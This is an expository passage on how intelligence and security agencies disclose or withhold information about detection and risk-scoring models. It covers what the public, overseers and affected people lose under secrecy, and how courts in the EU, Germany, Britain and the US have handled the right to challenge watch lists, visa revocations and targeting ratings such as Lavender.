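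An agency can also disclose test results instead of reasons. Overall error rates reveal no source and would let a customer estimate how often a detection is right. They would not have helped the quarry's owner, whose crane belonged to a group with a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. But if the agency published the rate for that group, the opposing army would learn that a crane on a gravel pad makes a cheap decoy.

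| Compromise | What the customer loses | What the overseer loses | What the public and affected people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions at several classification levels | Detail, and sometimes the caveats that went with it | Time, since somebody must check that the versions agree | Nearly everything, if no public version exists |
| Summary with the source removed | The means to tell whether two reports are independent | Little, if the original is available | The evidence they would need to rebut |
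| Cleared reviewers with full access | Little, but reviews usually come after the decision | Freedom to publish the reasons for a conclusion | Any way to check the reviewer |
| Test results instead of reasons | Whether this case is one of the errors | Grounds for detecting a forbidden input | An answer about their own case |

### Security or concealment

Agencies have a good argument for keeping some of this secret. An opponent who learns which signs a model depends on may keep that advantage for months while the agency collects new examples and retrains the model. Critics reply that secrecy lets an agency use a poor model for years without anyone outside noticing. The SKYNET slides support both arguments, because they listed travel and calling patterns that couriers could have changed and revealed that the error rates were based on seven known phones.

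The dispute is easier to settle for individual facts about a model than for the model as a whole.

| Fact about the model | What an opponent could do with it | What it tells someone judging the model |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the last test | Very little | Whether the results are out of date |
| Overall error rates | Estimate the chance of escaping detection | How often it fails on test cases |
| Number of known cases in the test | Estimate how many of its people or sites the agency has found | How uncertain the error rates are |
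| Conditions in which it fails | Create those conditions | Whether a particular case is doubtful |
| Threshold | Stay just below it | Little without the error rates |
| Inputs and weights | Hide or fake the decisive signs | Whether it relies on something irrelevant or unlawful |

On this comparison, an agency could often publish the date of the last test, and perhaps rounded error rates. The case for keeping thresholds and weights secret is strong. Whether to publish the number of known cases is harder to decide. If the NSA had disclosed that it had only seven, statisticians would have distrusted the results, and al-Qaeda would have learned how few of its couriers' phones the agency had identified.

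None of these risks justifies withholding the facts from a cleared overseer, who can read them without passing them to an opponent. More readers make a leak more likely, but a few reviewers add little to the number of people who already know. An agency therefore has a much weaker argument for refusing its own overseer than for refusing a newspaper.

Overseers can also publish criticism without exposing sources. CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens*, a public summary about how the Dutch services filter intercepted communications, reports that the services used terms inconsistently and lacked some of the checks that would help the filter work properly. An overseer could similarly report that an agency had not tested a detector on terrain like that where it was used.

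Reviewers with full access may still miss a weak model. If they check only legality, they may never ask for its error rates, and the analysts who know about its false alarms may have no reason to tell them. CETaS recommends a formal accreditation programme that would test AI systems against minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency. Each organisation would then approve particular uses. At the time of the CETaS study, the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for such systems. If accreditors could suspend a model and publish the number they had rejected, the public would have some evidence that secrecy was not protecting bad ones.

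## Explanation and challenge when the output is used against a person

An overseer with full access can find out whether an agency tested its model properly, but the owner of the quarry wants someone to accept that the supposed launcher was a crane. If the agency's software has also matched him to the arms broker on its watch list, he wants his name off that list. Whether he can get either depends on contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it corrected. European courts have begun to define what contestability requires when a decision involves software. American courts have dealt mainly with lists that officials compile, but their rulings suggest how they might treat a model.

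### What a person needs to challenge an output

| Use of the output | What can follow | When the person usually finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Refused boarding, repeated searches | At the airport, often without a reason |
| Border screening | Questioning, refused entry | At the border |
| Visa revocation | Loss of the right to stay, arrest, removal | By letter or email, or on arrest |
| Surveillance warrant | Interception of messages and calls | Usually never, unless a prosecution follows |
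| Detention | Loss of liberty | On arrest, sometimes without the real grounds |
| Targeting | Death | Too late |

To contest any of these decisions, a person needs at least notice, the gist of the reasons, access to the evidence (directly or through someone acting for them), and a body that can correct the record.

A gist has to be specific enough for the person to answer it. The quarry owner cannot rebut "security reasons," but if the agency tells him it believes he negotiated an arms sale abroad on March 4, he can produce witnesses who saw him at the quarry that day. Telling him this would not reveal a database, although it might expose an informant who attended the meeting.

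An explanation of the model is usually less useful to the person affected. He can do little with the fact that his surname raised a match score by 6.6 bits, unless he also learns that the software used the national frequency of a surname that is common in his region. An expert might spot that mistake, but most people would not.

A correction also has to reach any copies of the match. If the agency has shared it with an ally, deleting the agency's own record won't help the person at the ally's border.

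### Air passengers and self-learning systems

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send each passenger's booking record, including itinerary, contact, payment and luggage details, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff then check each match. In 2018 and 2019 they found that at least five in six of the people identified had been matched wrongly, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

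The court allowed the screening to continue but read the directive narrowly. It held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It also objected that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, staff cannot review the match properly, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy, in particular the chance to show that the result was discriminatory.

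Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal forum, calls the exact scope of this prohibition debatable. A model like the launcher detector stops learning when its developers finish training it, so it is arguably not self-learning in the court's sense. But its matches would be just as hard to explain, and the court's argument about remedies would apply equally. A readable point score would avoid both objections.

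The judgment also sets conditions for the human check. The criteria must take exonerating circumstances into account as well as incriminating ones. Staff need clear and objective rules for reviewing matches, must document the processing, and may not pass on a match if their review finds no reasonable suspicion. Authorities may not take a decision that significantly affects someone based solely on an automated match. In principle, these rules require a real review, but the experiments on overreliance suggest that a person who sees the machine's answer first will often accept it.

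Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to sue, but authorities need not show them the criteria at that stage. If a case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, "except in the case of threats to State security". Many cases built on intelligence would fall under that exception.

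### The part of the reasons that a state must disclose

The same court had already limited what a state can withhold on security grounds. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, lived lawfully in Britain from 1990 to 2005. The government cancelled his right of residence while he was abroad and refused him entry in 2006. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), which hears secret evidence. According to *Case C-300/11 ZZ v Secretary of State* (2013), a blog summary, SIAC dismissed the appeal in a closed judgment with full grounds and an open one with summary grounds, and he received only the open one.

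In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority must in any event tell the person the essence of the grounds, because protecting State security cannot have the effect of denying him the right to be heard. According to a press release reproduced by EIN (2013), a British immigration-law service, a state may withhold grounds that might compromise its security, but only so far as strictly necessary. The Court of Appeal in London applied the ruling and held that confidentiality could affect how the government disclosed the essence but could not justify withholding it (WLR Daily, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)*, 2014).

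Neither court had to say what counts as the essence of the grounds when the decision rests on a model's score. "Software rated you a high risk" would be an accurate summary, but ZZ could not have answered it, because it mentions nothing he did. The ruling therefore probably requires an authority to identify facts about the person that support the decision. An agency with only an opaque score would have no such facts to summarise.

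ZZ's claim rested on an EU citizen's right to enter other member states. Judging the Charter, a database of fundamental-rights cases, argues that the ruling should apply widely because the court worded it broadly. Even on that reading, the ruling would not help the quarry owner, whose quarry is outside the EU and whose dispute is with a foreign military.

### A right to an explanation, in a dispute over a phone contract

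A more detailed ruling on explaining automated decisions came from a dispute in Austria, where a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given her personal data "equal weighting" and supplied a score that indicated very good credit, so this explanation contradicted the decision.

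In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. This comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not meet the standard. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because a lay person could not follow them. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling the person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

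Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not generally deny access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

That would also be a sensible procedure for secret intelligence, but the ruling does not require it. The GDPR does not apply to national security, and a separate directive covers police data. The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. Agencies normally have an analyst confirm an output, so they could argue that the analyst made the decision, even if she spent only seconds on it.

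### German police platforms

Thousands of times a year, police in the German state of Hesse use hessenDATA, a platform that links previously separate databases. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not used it. In February 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down the provisions that let police in both states analyse data to prevent crimes before any identifiable danger had arisen.

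The data included files on witnesses, accident victims and people who had reported crimes. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in these files was "uninvolved", because having a record made a person involved. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2023) was concerned that software using these files could lead police to investigate people who had given no grounds for suspicion.

The court accepted that automated analysis can be lawful, but demanded stricter conditions the more the analysis reveals about people. It warned that self-learning systems can move so far from their original programming that state oversight becomes impossible, and allowed police to use them only with special procedural safeguards. A law that lets police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude self-learning systems.

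People rarely know that police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and courts have few chances to correct the rules. To compensate, the court calls for published general criteria, reliable documentation, and a written justification each time police analyse particular datasets to prevent particular crimes. Data protection officers can then check the justifications, even if they only sample them. This helps people who never learn that software examined them, but the justifications explain why police ran the analysis, not why the software picked out a given person.

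The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until September 30, 2023 at the latest. The judgment covers police powers, so it does not directly regulate how Germany's intelligence services use models.

### The AI Act's right and its exclusion

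Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to explanation, which does not depend on a decision being fully automated. A person can ask whoever used a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used in policing, migration and border control. The European Commission's examples include software that turns a traveller's history, travel patterns and watch-list matches into a risk score.

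EU or national law can create exceptions to the right, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have little practical effect alongside the GDPR. The right also gives people less than CK won, because an authority could describe the software's role ("it ranked travellers for examination") without explaining why it ranked this traveller highly.

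It is also unclear when the right takes effect. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the original date of August 2, 2026. A later amendment postponed the rules for this class of high-risk system to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. But *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in the ninth chapter. On a literal reading, the right already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so an authority could argue that it has no high-risk systems yet.

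Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the EU AI Act clause that excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. Because the exclusion requires exclusive use, if border police and a security service share one risk-scoring tool, the police's use of it should remain covered. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and that the EU Court could narrow the exclusion to fit its earlier case law. Until it does, a person on an intelligence watch list cannot use Article 86 against the agency that put them there.

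### American no-fly lists

Officials, not a model, nominate people for the US government's no-fly list, but it raises the same problem of contesting a prediction based on secret evidence. Thirteen citizens and permanent residents who could not board flights sued in *Latif v. Holder*. The government had answered their complaints with letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that this complaints process violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

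The government then agreed to tell Americans whether they were on the list and, where it judged this possible, to give them an unclassified summary of the reasons. Several plaintiffs learned that they were not on it. The remaining plaintiffs argued that the summaries were inadequate, and their experts added that nobody had measured how often the government's predictions about future terrorists were right. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the revised process, including the government's withholding of some reasons and evidence. People on the list could therefore learn their status and often received a partial summary of the reasons, but they did not receive error rates for the predictions.

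In January 2005, police at San Francisco's airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. She sued in 2006, and the case revealed that an FBI agent had filled in a form the wrong way round. After a trial, a judge ruled in January 2014 that the government had to correct its records and tell her that she was not on the no-fly list. The ruling did not require the government to give her a visa. Any reviewer could have understood the agent's mistake at once from the form, yet it took eight years of litigation to expose. A wrong weight in a matching model would be harder to find.

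### Journalists who said they were on a kill list

Ahmed Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist singled out in the SKYNET slides, sued the US government in 2017 with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who said he had narrowly survived five air strikes in Syria. They claimed to be on a list of people the government intended to kill and asked a court to remove them from it.

In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claims because he had not plausibly shown that he was on such a list. The slides suggested that the NSA was interested in his phone, but not that anyone planned to kill him. The judge let Kareem's case continue because a US citizen has a right to due process before his government kills him. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and in 2019 the judge dismissed Kareem's case too.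 An appeals court ended the case in 2021 on a different ground, holding that Kareem had not plausibly alleged that the United States had carried out the strikes or aimed them at him.

The judge's reading of the slides was sound. But the two men could not have shown that they were on a list without information that the government would neither confirm nor deny. Because they had no notice, the court never considered whether any evidence against them was reliable.

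### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who served during the war in Gaza. The officers described Lavender, a system that rated almost every person there from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on signs such as frequent changes of phone. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that a check of several hundred cases had found it right about 90 percent of the time, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

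On those figures, about 3,700 of the people marked were not militants, and reviewing all 37,000 would have taken roughly 206 hours. A check that only confirms a target's sex would catch almost none of the errors, since most wrongly marked people were also men. The 90 percent accuracy figure is also uncertain, because the people checking the sample presumably relied on similar intelligence.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Both sides could be describing the same software, because a program that cross-references sources can also produce a rating. They disagree about how much checking followed, which outsiders cannot determine without the logs for individual strikes.

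None of the 37,000 people had notice, a gist of the case against them or any way to appeal. Nobody proposes warning an enemy fighter of a strike, so a civilian wrongly marked as one depends entirely on the checks staff make beforehand. Explaining the rating to the analyst can therefore matter a great deal, provided she has time to read the explanation and enough other evidence to reject the rating.

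### Flagging visa holders

Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was starting "Catch and Revoke", an AI-assisted programme to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. The programme was to include reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. A senior official told Axios that ignoring publicly available information would be negligent and called AI one of the resources the government now had.

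The department has not published an error rate. Suppose the software reviews 50,000 accounts, and 100 of the account holders have really endorsed such a group. If it finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag 589 people, about 85 percent of them innocent. The real rate of wrong flags may be higher than 1 percent, because it is hard for a text model to distinguish an endorsement from a quotation, a news report or a sarcastic remark.

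It is unclear how many revocations began with software. At a 2025 trial in Boston over the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics, an immigration official testified that most of the names his team examined came from a private website that lists critics of Israel. The judge ruled that September that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech, but he did not rule on whether a machine may select people for review.

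A visa holder has few ways to contest the result. US law bars courts from reviewing a visa revocation except in a deportation case where the revocation is the only ground, so a student who is abroad when the department cancels the visa cannot challenge the decision in court. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional rights protect noncitizens in the United States too.

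### Could a special advocate test a model?

Britain handles secret evidence by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the closed material and argues for the excluded person in hearings that the person cannot attend. After seeing the material, the advocate needs directions from the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC) before communicating with the person about it. An advocate is far better than no representation, but cannot freely ask the person the questions that the evidence raises.

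How much an advocate needs the person's help to challenge an output depends on what is wrong with it. If the quarry owner's match rests on a surname and birth year that 200 other people share, an advocate can show this from the agency's own records. If the agency believes that his passport is forged, the advocate may need to know that he renewed it last year and still has the old one, and only he can tell them that. An advocate can ask him in advance for every passport, address and job, but at that point neither of them knows which detail will matter.

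Testing the software requires technical as well as legal expertise. In CK's case, the Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what she would need to check her credit score. The expert asked for her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, the ranges of data that produced the same value, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated with the same rule. This list is a good starting point for what a cleared advocate should demand, although the EU Court did not make it the standard for what a person must receive.

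If the matcher adds up weights, the agency could disclose the whole model. An expert examining a neural matcher would have to alter the owner's records and rerun the model to see how the result changes. The expert would also need enough comparable cases to estimate the error rate. If the agency produced 30 earlier matches of people with common surnames and none was wrong, the true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. With 300 such matches and no errors, it would probably be no more than 1 percent. An agency might not have 300 matches that it has confirmed to be right or wrong.

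Special advocates do not usually have an expert to help them. In 2011 a group of them told the British government that they could not in practice call their own evidence. An advocate without an expert can read a test report and ask why it leaves out people like her client, but she cannot tell whether an altered record would have changed the result. SIAC could appoint a cleared expert, as the Vienna court did, and order the agency to run the tests the expert requests.

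The United States has a partial equivalent for surveillance. The court that approves foreign-intelligence warrants can appoint cleared outside advisers, including technical ones, when an application raises a novel or significant question. They advise the court and do not represent the person under surveillance, who normally never learns of the case.
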